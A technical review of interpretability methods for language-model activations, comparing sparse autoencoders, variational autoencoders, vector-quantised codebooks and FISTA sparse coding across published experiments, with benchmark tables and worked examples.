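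All the methods reconstructed the points almost perfectly. The VAE used 13 latents for every flat subspace, close to the sum of the three subspaces' dimensions, 12, as expected from the argument about fixed sparsity. For the curved manifolds the sum is 30, but the VAE used only 17 to 21 latents, so its nonlinear decoder may have partly avoided the problem.

The comparison is less fair to the SAEs because Lu and colleagues averaged each latent's activity over a whole manifold before deciding whether it was active. The TopK SAE had only four active latents at each point of a flat subspace, but different points used different sets, so as many as 10 counted as active over the whole subspace. This is a failure if the aim is to measure dimension, but separate latents for different regions of a subspace could be useful for interpretability.

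### Images, activations and embeddings

The true dimensions of real data are unknown, so Lu and colleagues measured reconstruction error and the average number of active latents per input. They tuned the L1 and logarithmic penalties to roughly match the VAE's error. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits and FashionMNIST images of clothing. The language-model data were about 2.1 million activations, each with 512 numbers, from a middle layer of a Pythia model. The Yelp dataset contained 200,000 embeddings, which are vectors that each summarise a whole text. Each cell gives the error followed by the number of active latents. Lower is better for both, and errors are comparable only within a row.

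| Data | SAE, L1 | SAE, logarithmic | SAE, TopK | VAE | VAEase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4 / 19.1 | 9.84 / 18.5 | 10.1 / 16.0 | 9.81 / 18.0 | 9.71 / 16.2 |
| FashionMNIST | 8.69 / 19.0 | 8.95 / 17.8 | 8.11 / 15.0 | 8.42 / 18.1 | 8.39 / 12.4 |
| Pythia activations | 46.2 / 38.2 | 45.1 / 58.2 | 45.1 / 30.0 | 48.0 / 87.9 | 39.5 / 22.5 |
| Yelp embeddings | 0.224 / 61.9 | 0.230 / 56.0 | 0.217 / 30.0 | 0.277 / 90.0 | 0.187 / 16.7 |

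The images provide only a mild test of adaptive sparsity. On MNIST, VAEase used nearly the same latents for every image. The sets it used differed by an average of 0.49 latents between images of different digits and 0.31 between images of the same digit. The averages were higher on FashionMNIST, at 2.11 between types of clothing and 0.68 within a type.

Lu and colleagues also used MNIST to train an image generator that takes 16 random numbers as input, so its images could vary in at most 16 dimensions. VAEase used 14.9 latents on average for these images. Two methods based on diffusion models, another kind of image generator, estimated 106 and 170 dimensions.

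VAEase had its clearest advantage on the language data, with both the lowest error and the fewest active latents. The ordinary VAE did worst on both measures. Text covers many subjects, and a code with a fixed set of active coordinates must keep a coordinate on for every input if some inputs need it.

However, the autoencoders for the Pythia activations had only 300 latents, fewer than the activations' 512 dimensions. Researchers normally use SAEs with many more latents than the activations have dimensions, so the experiment doesn't test VAEase under those conditions.

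The SAE baselines were also simple. VAEase has an extra linear layer that computes σ, so it can determine whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it is active. A Gated SAE makes the same separation and would have been a closer comparison. Lu and colleagues suggest that the TopK SAE did worse because it had to use 30 latents for every input. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already relaxed this restriction, but BatchTopK is not among the baselines.

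Nobody judged what the latents meant, since Lu and colleagues put explaining the language model outside the scope of their work. They counted active latents, reasoning that fewer are easier to explain. The absorbing "short" latent and the "red triangle" latent from the previous section are counterexamples, since both make a code sparser but harder to interpret. VAEase's sparser codes might have either problem.

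### Adding noise to a TopK autoencoder

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, combined the methods differently, treating each SAE latent as the mean of a Gaussian and keeping a TopK step to choose the active latents. They expected the sampling noise to push features apart and make the dictionary better organised, but it did not do so in their tests on Pythia-70M, a small language model.

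Baker and Li needed the TopK step because the KL term alone did not make the codes sparse. With the standard deviation fixed at 1, the KL term reduces to half the sum of the squared means. One latent with a strength of 2 then gives a penalty of 2, whereas two latents with the same direction and a strength of 1 each give a total penalty of 1. An L1 penalty would be 2 in both cases. The squared penalty therefore favours spreading a feature over several latents. Their released code also did no sampling, so their variational SAE was in effect an ordinary TopK SAE with a squared penalty.

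Switching sampling on reduced the share of variance explained from 90.0 to 32.9 per cent. Removing the KL term brought it back only to about 35 per cent, so most of the damage came from the noise. The noise is harmful because it is added before TopK selects the latents, so it can change which ones are kept. For example, if two latents have strengths of 1.00 and 0.98 and only one can be kept, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each makes TopK keep the weaker one about 44 per cent of the time.

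In one trained model, 71 per cent of the latents selected with noise were outside the 256 that TopK would have chosen without it. For 24 per cent of the selected latents, the encoder's output was zero, so noise alone had activated them. Baker and Li then varied the initial noise level and tried two other ways of selecting latents. The table gives the percentage of variance explained.

| Initial standard deviation | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
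|---|---|---|---|
| No sampling | 90.0 | 95.1 | 92.1 |
| 0.050 | 74.9 | 76.9 | 78.5 |
| 0.135 | 61.1 | 62.3 | 70.7 |
| 0.607 | 25.2 | 24.6 | 34.0 |

With JumpReLU, the noise also changed the number of active latents. At the highest noise level, an average of 122 were active against a target of 256, because noise pushed latents below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds.

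These results count against adding Gaussian noise just before a hard selection step such as TopK. They don't contradict the results for VAEase, which has no TopK step and learns a separate noise level for each latent and input. Baker and Li tested one layer of one small model, with a single dictionary size and target sparsity.

Two standard tests meant to measure whether the latents were useful gave opposite results. Both used short biographies of professors and nurses. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) removes latents that encode an irrelevant attribute, such as gender, and measures how much this reduces a classifier's bias. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether researchers can remove the latents for one class without disturbing the others. The variational SAE, without sampling, scored 0.102 on SCR and 0.106 on TPP. An ordinary TopK SAE, cut down to the same number of working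 latents, scored 0.020 on SCR and 0.191 on TPP.

Reporting only SCR would have made the variational version look better organised. In a 2026 audit cited by Baker and Li, David Chanin recommends against both tests. He found that SCR ranked a perfect dictionary for artificial data below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

Baker and Li suggest randomising whether a latent activates and calculating its strength separately. *Probabilistic TopK Sparse Autoencoder for Interpreting the Activations of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with similar random gates. These gates follow a Binary Concrete distribution, a smooth approximation to an on-or-off choice that lets training adjust the probability of switching a latent on. A latent that would otherwise never be selected is sometimes switched on and can then be trained.

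On GPT-2 and Qwen3, this gave a consistently better trade-off than the baselines when few latents were active, and it used more of the dictionary. A latent's strength was also a better indication of how confident one could be that its feature was present. In an ordinary SAE, a weak activation might mean that the feature is faint or that the encoder has barely detected it.

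## Vector-quantised and sparse autoencoders on the same hidden states

A codebook assigns each token one code without an activation strength, so there are no weak activations to interpret. Two studies by overlapping teams at Dalhousie University and the University of Calgary compare codebooks with SAEs as tools for explaining language models.

Ankur Garg, Xuemin Yu and colleagues describe the earlier method, CLVQ-VAE, in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*. They object to feature splitting in SAEs. In *Facilitating Audits of Language Models*, a summary for general readers, Garg, Yu and Sajjad give the example of separate features for "great", "awesome" and "superb", which a researcher must then combine by hand. They would prefer a single code for praise.

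### Predicting a later layer

CLVQ-VAE takes the activations at one layer and predicts those a few layers later. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so much of the stream's content persists across layers, and separate autoencoders for neighbouring layers would keep finding the same concepts.

For an activation x, the encoder computes

z = (1 − α)x + α LN(Wx + b),

where W and b are learned and LN rescales the numbers in a vector to a standard mean and spread. The mixing weight α is also learned but can't exceed 0.5, which stops the encoder from changing the activation too much. The quantiser then replaces z with one of 400 codebook entries. During training it draws at random from the five nearest entries, favouring the closer ones, to keep more of the codebook in use.

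The decoder is a six-layer transformer that reads the codes for a whole text and predicts all the later activations at once. It also receives the encoder's unquantised outputs through cross-attention.

### Removing a concept from a sentence

The researchers used three classification datasets with 9,000 to 16,000 training texts each. ERASER-Movie contains positive and negative film reviews, and Jigsaw contains toxic and non-toxic online comments. AG News contains news reports in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The language models were BERT and its variant RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on the tasks, and Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, which were prompted to do them.

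To test a concept, the researchers first find the token that contributed most to the model's prediction, using a method called Layer Integrated Gradients. That token's code supplies a direction v. They remove this direction from x, the vector that represents the whole sentence at the lower layer:

x′ = x − (x·v / ‖v‖²)v.

Removing the component of x = (2, 1) along v = (2, 2) leaves (0.5, −0.5). A probe trained on the unaltered sentence vectors then classifies the altered ones. If its accuracy falls, the probe relied on that direction. The language model never runs on the altered vectors, so the fall is in the probe's accuracy, although the summary for general readers calls it "model accuracy".

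For comparison, the researchers tested hierarchical clustering, a VQ-VAE that reconstructs the same layer, and both single-layer and cross-layer SAEs. For the SAEs, they removed the encoder-weight directions of the token's ten most active latents all at once. The table gives the percentage drop in the probe's accuracy.

| Dataset and model | Clustering | Single-layer VQ-VAE | Single-layer SAE | Cross-layer SAE | CLVQ-VAE |
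|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER-Movie, RoBERTa | 28.6 | 92.8 | 74.7 | 50.3 | 93.2 |
| ERASER-Movie, BERT | 6.0 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 43.5 | 35.6 |
| ERASER-Movie, Llama | 14.1 | 11.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.3 |
| ERASER-Movie, Qwen | 22.8 | 29.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 30.0 |
| Jigsaw, RoBERTa | 38.3 | 1.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 | 32.8 |
| Jigsaw, BERT | 15.8 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 18.0 |
| Jigsaw, Llama | 7.5 | 9.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
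| Jigsaw, Qwen | 23.6 | 28.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30.1 |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 46.7 | 86.1 | 81.8 | 54.9 | 86.4 |
| AG News, BERT | 10.5 | 10.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 13.0 |
| AG News, Llama | 4.7 | 1.8 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| AG News, Qwen | 15.0 | 19.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 15.1 |

CLVQ-VAE causes the largest fall in five of the 12 settings, more than any other method, but its results range from 1.6 to 93.2 per cent. On BERT with AG News, the single-layer SAE causes a fall of 64.4 per cent, compared with 13.0 per cent for CLVQ-VAE. Predicting a later layer instead of the same one adds more than ten points in only two settings.

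On BERT with AG News, removing only the direction of the cross-layer SAE's most active latent reduced accuracy from 74.6 to 30.7 per cent, so the SAEs' advantage of removing ten directions instead of one doesn't explain their success there. The SAEs had almost no effect on Llama and Qwen, which Garg and colleagues attribute to concepts being split across latents. Choosing latents by strength may also have contributed, since Templeton and colleagues found that several of the most active latents in Claude were not very informative. The SAEs also had to learn between 24,576 and 65,536 latents from these small datasets, whereas Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations.

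### A probe that is almost always wrong

The fall of 93.2 per cent takes the probe's accuracy on film reviews from 87.8 to 5.9 per cent. With two classes, a probe with no information about sentiment would be right about half the time. Reversing this probe's answers would make it right 94 per cent of the time, so the information is still there. The projection seems to have flipped the sentiment in the sentence vector without erasing it.

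An example shows how this could happen. Suppose the first coordinate is something all reviews share and the second is sentiment. A positive review at (1, 0.3) contains a word with the code (1, 1). Projecting out the code gives (0.35, −0.35), which looks negative. A negative review at (1, −0.3) with the code (1, −1) becomes (0.35, 0.35), which looks positive. Each code includes the shared part, so the projection subtracts a large multiple of the code and removes more sentiment than the review had.

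The real codes are similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.75 for RoBERTa on ERASER-Movie and 0.91 on AG News. To test whether removing any code would do the same damage, Garg and colleagues removed other codes that were in use elsewhere. For RoBERTa on AG News, removing the assigned code reduced accuracy from 72.8 to 9.9 per cent, while removing other codes reduced it to 28.6 per cent, so about 70 per cent of the fall didn't depend on removing the right concept. Removing a random direction reduced accuracy only to 68.8 per cent.

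The assigned code did more damage than the others in eight of the nine settings tested, all except Qwen on AG News, so the test detects something specific to the sentence. But an SAE's encoder directions are not averages of activations and need not contain the shared part, so the test may favour codebooks and clusters for a reason unrelated to the quality of their concepts.

### Information that bypasses the codes

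CLVQ-VAE's decoder also receives the unquantised encoder outputs, so it could predict the later layer well even if the codes lacked the necessary information. Garg and colleagues argue that this extra input can supply low-level detail and let the codes represent broader concepts. They also trained a version whose decoder receives only the codes. Each cell below gives the percentage fall in probe accuracy for the full version, then for the codes-only version.

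| Dataset | RoBERTa | BERT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER-Movie | 93.2 / 93.6 | 35.6 / 8.3 | 30.0 / 16.9 |
| Jigsaw | 32.8 / 43.5 | 18.0 / 2.7 | 30.1 / 28.6 |
| AG News | 86.4 / 85.3 | 13.0 / 0.2 | 15.1 / 9.5 |

The projection removes only a code's direction, so the bypass can't directly inflate these figures. But the bypass does seem to help training find directions that the probe uses, as Garg and colleagues suggest. The effect in BERT nearly disappears when all the information has to pass through the codes, so these results don't show that a strict discrete bottleneck finds better concepts than an SAE.

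### Judgements by language models and people

Four language models rated how well each method's concept explained a prediction, on a scale of 1 (poor), 2 (fair) and 3 (good). They received words or sentences that the method had assigned to the concept. For the SAE, each concept was a single latent. The average ratings were all below fair: 1.89 for CLVQ-VAE, 1.82 for the single-layer VQ-VAE, 1.80 for the cross-layer SAE and 1.68 for clustering.

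According to the paper's abstract, the judges ranked CLVQ-VAE first in 66.7 per cent of comparisons. That figure comes from comparing the methods' average ratings in pairs, and a method wins even if its average is only slightly higher. The judges agreed closely about the methods on Jigsaw (0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1) but hardly at all on AG News (0.23).

In the human study, 14 people looked at word clouds for 19 film reviews and guessed how the model had classified each one, without seeing the review. They were right 78 per cent of the time with CLVQ-VAE's clouds and 54 per cent with clouds from clustering, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing. The clouds could also suggest why the model made a mistake. The model classified one review as negative although it praised some actors' impersonations, and the cloud for that review contained "fake", "parody" and "ripped". The study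 didn't include SAEs, so it doesn't show whether people find codes easier to interpret than latents.

### A codebook for the last layer

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method, VQLC, which reconstructs a frozen model's last-layer activations from the codes alone. The encoder adds the output of a small nonlinear network to a linear map of the activation. The quantiser picks the nearest of 400 codebook entries, and a decoder with the same two parts rebuilds the activation. Training uses straight-through gradients and reassigns codes that fall out of use. After training, the researchers average the encoder outputs assigned to each code and treat that average as the concept's direction.

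The main aim of VQLC was to replace hierarchical clustering, which needed 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 tokens. VQLC needed about 2.5 gigabytes for 500,000 tokens, and k-means, a faster clustering method, needed 17.5.

The datasets are the same as for CLVQ-VAE. The ablation test also projects out a direction, but now from the last-layer vector that the model uses to make its decision. It measures the change in the model's confidence, so it no longer depends on a separate probe. VQLC often did little better than clustering. For RoBERTa on AG News, the confidence change was 0.726 with VQLC, 0.718 with k-means and 0.722 with hierarchical clustering. The advantage was clearer for Llama on Jigsaw, where the change was 0.123 with VQLC, 0.050 with k-means and 0.080 with hierarchical clustering.

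For the comparison with SAEs, Yu and colleagues switched to Qwen3.5-2B, which has public SAEs from the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026). They assigned each token to its most active latent, averaged the activations of all tokens with the same latent, and projected out that average.

| Dataset | Method | Confidence change | Number of concepts | Active rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | VQLC | 0.444 | 399 | 0.890 |
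| AG News | SAE | 0.338 | 1,834 | 0.375 |
| ERASER-Movie | VQLC | 0.296 | 398 | 0.739 |
| ERASER-Movie | SAE | 0.058 | 601 | 0.216 |
| Jigsaw | VQLC | 0.304 | 398 | 0.779 |
| Jigsaw | SAE | 0.093 | 918 | 0.199 |

The active rate appears to be the share of a method's concepts that occur in the test texts. If so, about 690 of the SAE's concepts occur in AG News, compared with 355 of VQLC's, even though the SAE's rate is lower. A large general dictionary will contain many latents that never activate on a small test set.

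### One latent out of fifty

The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* for this model have about 32,000 latents and keep 50 or 100 of them active for each token. Using only the strongest latent turns the SAE into a codebook, a use it was not trained for. If a latent for punctuation is slightly stronger than one for baseball, the token joins the punctuation group and the baseball latent has no effect on the comparison. The SAEs were also trained on general pretraining text, whereas VQLC learned its codes from the texts of each task.

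Yu and colleagues tried using the five strongest latents, but treated each set of five as a separate concept. This produced 176,251 concepts for AG News, and the confidence change fell to 0.167. They also tested the latents more directly in Qwen and Gemma-3-4B by setting them to zero, decoding the result and passing it to the model.

| Model and dataset | VQLC | Strongest SAE latent set to zero | Five strongest set to zero |
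|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AG News | 0.444 | 0.030 | 0.207 |
| Qwen, ERASER-Movie | 0.296 | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| Qwen, Jigsaw | 0.304 | 0.103 | 0.327 |
| Gemma, AG News | 0.180 | 0.197 | 0.229 |
| Gemma, ERASER-Movie | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| Gemma, Jigsaw | 0.130 | 0.039 | 0.024 |

VQLC is still ahead in four of the six settings, but the SAE does better on Qwen with Jigsaw and on Gemma with AG News. The SAE's result on Jigsaw is mixed, because it changed the predicted label for only 28 per cent of the texts, compared with 57 per cent for VQLC. Part of the SAE's effect may come from replacing the activation with an imperfect copy. Yu and colleagues give no figures for an unedited copy, which would separate the effect of the replacement from that of the edit.

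The VQLC paper describes SAEs as complementary to VQLC rather than as a competing baseline. An SAE divides an activation into many features spread across the activation space, while VQLC sorts activations into a few hundred groups that matter for a task. Using them for different purposes is reasonable, because a single VQLC code may be enough to explain briefly why a report was classified as business news, but it doesn't show everything the activation contains.

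The tasks also suit the codebook, since each has only two or four broad classes. VQLC's codes for AG News include one for baseball players, such as "Jeter" and "Ramirez", and another for football clubs, such as "Arsenal" and "Chelsea". Either code is enough to identify a sports report, though neither records who beat whom, and leaving out that detail would not lower the score on any of the tests.

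### Two properties and one code

Suppose each token has a topic, either sport or business, and a role, either the doer or the thing acted on. Topic changes the activation a lot and role changes it a little, with the four combinations at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). A codebook with two entries has the lowest squared error, 1 per token, when the entries are at (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Dividing the tokens by role instead would give an error of 9. The codebook therefore keeps the topic and loses the role, and a topic-classification task would not show that the role is missing.

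Four entries would represent both properties exactly, one for each pair of values. With ten topics and five roles, the codebook needs 50 entries, while a sparse code needs 15 directions because it can activate one topic direction and one role direction together. Each additional yes-or-no property doubles the number of entries needed. VQLC's 400 entries could distinguish every combination of at most eight such properties, since eight give 256 combinations and nine give 512. The 176,251 sets of five SAE latents show the same growth in real data.

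As with the days of the week, a codebook's index numbers don't show how its entries are related, even when there are enough entries. CLVQ-VAE gives the word "Sydney" one code in a report about Olympic gymnasts and another in a report about a mining company, and nothing in the codes indicates that both reports mention the same city.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) argue in *Representation Learning* that a clustering method needs parameters in proportion to the number of regions it distinguishes, because each region has its own. A sparse code reuses the same elements in many combinations, so with *k* active elements it can distinguish up to about 2ᵏ regions. They suggest running several clusterings in parallel, so that each input belongs to one group in each clustering. Tamkin and colleagues add several codes together, which also lets a codebook reuse its entries.

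Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, provide some evidence from whole documents. They encoded 127,600 AG News reports with 16 on-or-off features, about six of them active per report, and separately clustered the same embeddings with k-means. Knowing a report's cluster left an average of 58 per cent of the uncertainty about each feature with 32 clusters, and 49 per cent with 256. One combination of features selected both "IBM to make digital image sensors for Kodak", which AG News files under business, and a report about an auction of internet patents, which it files under science and technology.

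Other binary codes that Iacus and Qi tested also varied within clusters, so the remaining uncertainty alone doesn't show that the features are meaningful. A comparison of two groups of sports reports that differed in only one feature is better evidence. "Touchdown" or "quarterback" appeared in 46 per cent of the reports with the feature and 2 per cent of those without it. For "home run" or "inning", the figures were 1 per cent and 24 per cent.

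## Sparse autoencoders and new combinations of known concepts

An SAE whose directions can be reused in many combinations should handle a pair of concepts that never occurred together in its training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data and found that SAEs mostly failed.

The smallest example has three concepts in a two-dimensional space, with at most two active at once. If the concepts are dog, snow and car, the training data pair dogs with snow and snow with cars, while the test data pair dogs with cars. A classifier has to decide whether the dog concept's strength is above 0.5.

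### Encoded but not readable

Suppose dog, snow and car have the three directions from the opening section, which are 120 degrees apart. Dog is (1, 0), snow is (−0.5, 0.87) and car is (−0.5, −0.87). Every activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its concept's strength, so all three concepts are linearly encoded. A concept is linearly readable only if one fixed weighted sum of the activation's numbers gives that concept's strength whatever other concepts are present.

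For an activation (y₁, y₂), the sum y₁ + 0.58y₂ equals the dog's strength when the dog appears with snow. For snow and cars without a dog, the sum is zero or negative, also on the correct side of 0.5. A linear probe that learned this sum would therefore make no mistakes on the training pairs. But when a dog appears with a car, the sum equals the dog's strength minus the car's. A dog at 0.8 and a car at 0.5 give the activation (0.55, −0.43) and a sum of 0.3, which is below 0.5, so the probe misses the dog. If both strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probe is right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for always answering "no".

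The two strengths can still be recovered from the activation. The point (0.55, −0.43) lies between the dog and car directions, and no other pair of directions can produce it with positive strengths. A decoder can identify the active pair and then solve for the strengths, 0.8 and 0.5, but identifying the pair requires a nonlinear step.

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, describes how wide an activation must be for such a decoder to work. A linear map needs a much wider activation, as the opening section explained, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues quantify the difference. With a million concepts (*d*), of which 100 (*k*) are active, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions, from the formula k ln(d/k), and linear recovery needs about 20,000, from (k²/ln k) ln(d/k). A typical activation of 4,096 numbers would be wide enough for nonlinear recovery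 but much too narrow for linear recovery.

Both formulas omit constant factors, so they show how the required widths grow, not the exact number of dimensions a model needs. In the simulations, nonlinear recovery took about twice the width given by the formula, which would be about 1,840 dimensions here. Shi and colleagues point out that the linear requirement applies to a map that recovers every combination of active features. A probe for one concept may need far fewer dimensions if the most troublesome combinations rarely occur in text.

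### A fresh calculation for every input

Sparse coding computes a new code for each activation. Given a dictionary W and an activation y, it looks for the code h that minimises

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of absolute weights. FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, starts with every weight at zero. In each round it compares the copy with the activation, adjusts all the weights to reduce the error, and moves each weight a little towards zero. It also carries over part of the previous round's change, which speeds up convergence. This usually takes 100 to 300 rounds.

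Repeating the calculation helps when directions overlap. Suppose the dictionary holds (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (1, 0). Both directions partly match the activation, so a first step of size 0.5 gives weights of 0.5 and 0.4. Without the penalty and the carried-over change, the next two rounds give 0.59 and 0.40, then 0.635 and 0.364. The weights eventually approach 1 and 0, because the first direction accounts for the whole activation.

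An SAE's encoder instead applies the same learned calculation once to each input. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the work of learning the calculation is spread over all later uses. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code for an input and the best sparse code for that input.

The example with dogs, snow and cars shows why this gap can remain even with a perfect dictionary. A latent gives the dog's exact strength when snow is present only if its encoder weights are perpendicular to the snow direction. For the strength to be exact when a car is present, the weights must also be perpendicular to the car direction. In a plane, only weights of zero satisfy both conditions. If the training data never pair dogs with cars, the encoder can fit the dog's strength perfectly without meeting the second condition.

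*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified SAE whose encoder reuses the decoder's directions and adds no constants. In one example, three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this loss is unavoidable because the three directions sum to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activation. But sparse coding with a very small penalty would return roughly 0.4 and 0.2 for the first two concepts, while the SAE loses the second. Cui and colleagues prove that this kind of SAE recovers the true features when they are so sparse that two or more are almost never active at once.

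Even an exact solver needs the right dictionary. If the dictionary is known, a standard condition for recovering codes with *k* active concepts is the restricted isometry property,

(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Wh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²,

for every h with at most 2*k* nonzero weights and some δ below 1. The opening section's condition on 2*k* directions ensures that two different sparse codes never give the same activation. This property also keeps their activations a minimum distance apart, so a little noise is less likely to confuse them.

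Finding the dictionary from activations alone is harder. If y = Az, then y also equals (AM)(M⁻¹z) for any invertible matrix M, so without further assumptions many dictionaries fit equally well. Classical results show that sufficiently sparse and varied data determine the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its directions, but they don't guarantee that a training method will find it.

### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

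Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with 50 to 10,000 artificial concepts with random directions. One target concept appeared only with concepts from one half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the other half in the test data. The concepts in that other half had also appeared in training, but without the target. For each method, the same kind of simple classifier then used the codes to predict whether the target's strength was above 0.5.

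Using FISTA with the true dictionary (the "oracle"), the classifier reached about 97 per cent accuracy on the new combinations at every size. The activations therefore contained enough information to solve the task.

They also tested DL-FISTA, which learns its dictionary by alternating between computing codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary to fit them. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the codes match the true concepts and is 1 for perfect recovery. With 100 concepts, ten of them active, in 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. The ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. On the new combinations, the classifier was 88 per cent accurate with DL-FISTA's codes, 68 per cent accurate with the raw activations,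 and less accurate still with the SAE codes.

To separate the encoder's effect from the dictionary's, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The MCC mostly stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, while DL-FISTA reached 0.75 to 0.95 with its own dictionary. Starting FISTA from the SAE's code made no difference once it had converged. With 5,000 concepts, tuning the penalty λ raised the MCC from 0.25 to about 0.4 for some SAEs, compared with about 0.95 for the oracle. They conclude that the main fault is in the dictionary, whose directions are often far from the true ones.

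The TopK SAE with 100 concepts is an exception. Its dictionary directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA with this dictionary reached an MCC of 0.87 on the new combinations. Only about half of the latents its encoder activated were correct, so in this case the encoder seems to be a larger problem than the dictionary.

A more powerful encoder doesn't necessarily help with new combinations. In the three-concept example, adding a layer of 256 units made recovery nearly perfect on the training pairs, but the SAE still represented every point from the withheld pair using those training pairs.

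DL-FISTA also failed at larger sizes. With 5,000 concepts, neither it nor the SAEs found the right directions. The TopK SAE activated about the right number of latents (ten), but only 3 per cent were correct. With 10,000 concepts, DL-FISTA's MCC was only about 0.3, although it did almost equally well on old and new combinations. Its codes also became less useful than the raw activations for predicting the target. These experiments are strong evidence that a good dictionary would solve the problem, but they don't show how to learn one at the sizes language models seem to require.

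### How much carries over to language

The artificial data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction, and their random directions suit compressed sensing. A language model, by contrast, may have concepts that form a circle, as the days of the week do. Nobody knows the model's true dictionary, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could test only how useful the codes were for classification.

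The experiments used eight text-classification datasets, including news topics, product reviews and biographies. The dictionaries had 2,048 entries for Pythia-70M and 16,384 for Gemma-2-2B. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| SAE codes | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| DL-FISTA codes | 92.38 | 95.79 |

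With Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points. It beat the raw activations on six, but its average advantage was less than 0.2 points. For Pythia, that advantage was about as large as the variation between training runs. The Pythia dictionaries were also trained on only 50,000 tokens, so these results don't test a well-trained SAE.

None of these datasets withholds a combination of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark does so for natural language. The results show that FISTA is practical on real activations and may produce slightly more useful codes, but not that the SAEs fail on new combinations in text or that their dictionary directions are wrong.

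The experiments on sentence VAEs and T5VQVAE described earlier don't fill this gap. The closest is T5VQVAE's test on mathematical expressions with unfamiliar variables, but it introduces new symbols instead of recombining known ones. A comparable test could remove from the training data every sentence in which something is done to an animal, while keeping sentences in which animals act and sentences in which something is done to other nouns. If the autoencoder could still reconstruct "the dog chased the cat", that would be better evidence of reusable roles than a cluster or a smooth path. A model with one code per token might pass this test, but a codebook with one entry per sentence would fail because it would have no entry for the new combination.

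### SAE probes and ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had already found that SAE codes rarely helped with classification. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical, and mainly used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic classifier on them. They compared these SAE probes with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

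If researchers try many SAEs and report whichever does best on the test data, some will win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's set of methods would improve the final result. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then used separate test data to measure its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

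The researchers had expected SAEs to do better when data were scarce or unbalanced, since a few meaningful latents should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw activation values. But on average, SAE probes gave no improvement with as few as two training examples, with classes as unbalanced as 5 to 95, or with up to half of the training labels randomly flipped. The label-flipping test compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

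One of the tests with changed data resembles a test of new combinations. The researchers trained a probe to detect the phrase "living room" in English and tested it on French translations. The most relevant latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The SAE seems to have learned "living room in English" as one feature, much like the "red triangle" latent in the section on curved concepts. But the researchers withheld the French phrase only from the probe. The SAE may have seen it during its own training and represented it with another latent, so this isn't the failure that Barin-Pacela and colleagues produced with artificial data.

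Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reported another negative result in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples included four jailbreaks, texts meant to get round a model's refusals. The 3,850 examples in the final test came from different collections and included two new jailbreaks. Some harmless requests also contained harmful text, for example asking the model to put it in capital letters.

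An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on this final test. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fit the training data and worked on similar new examples, but it did noticeably worse on the final test. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. These probes had a lower AUC than probes trained on the original activations, by 0.002 on examples similar to the training data and by 0.048 on the final test. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly under new conditions.

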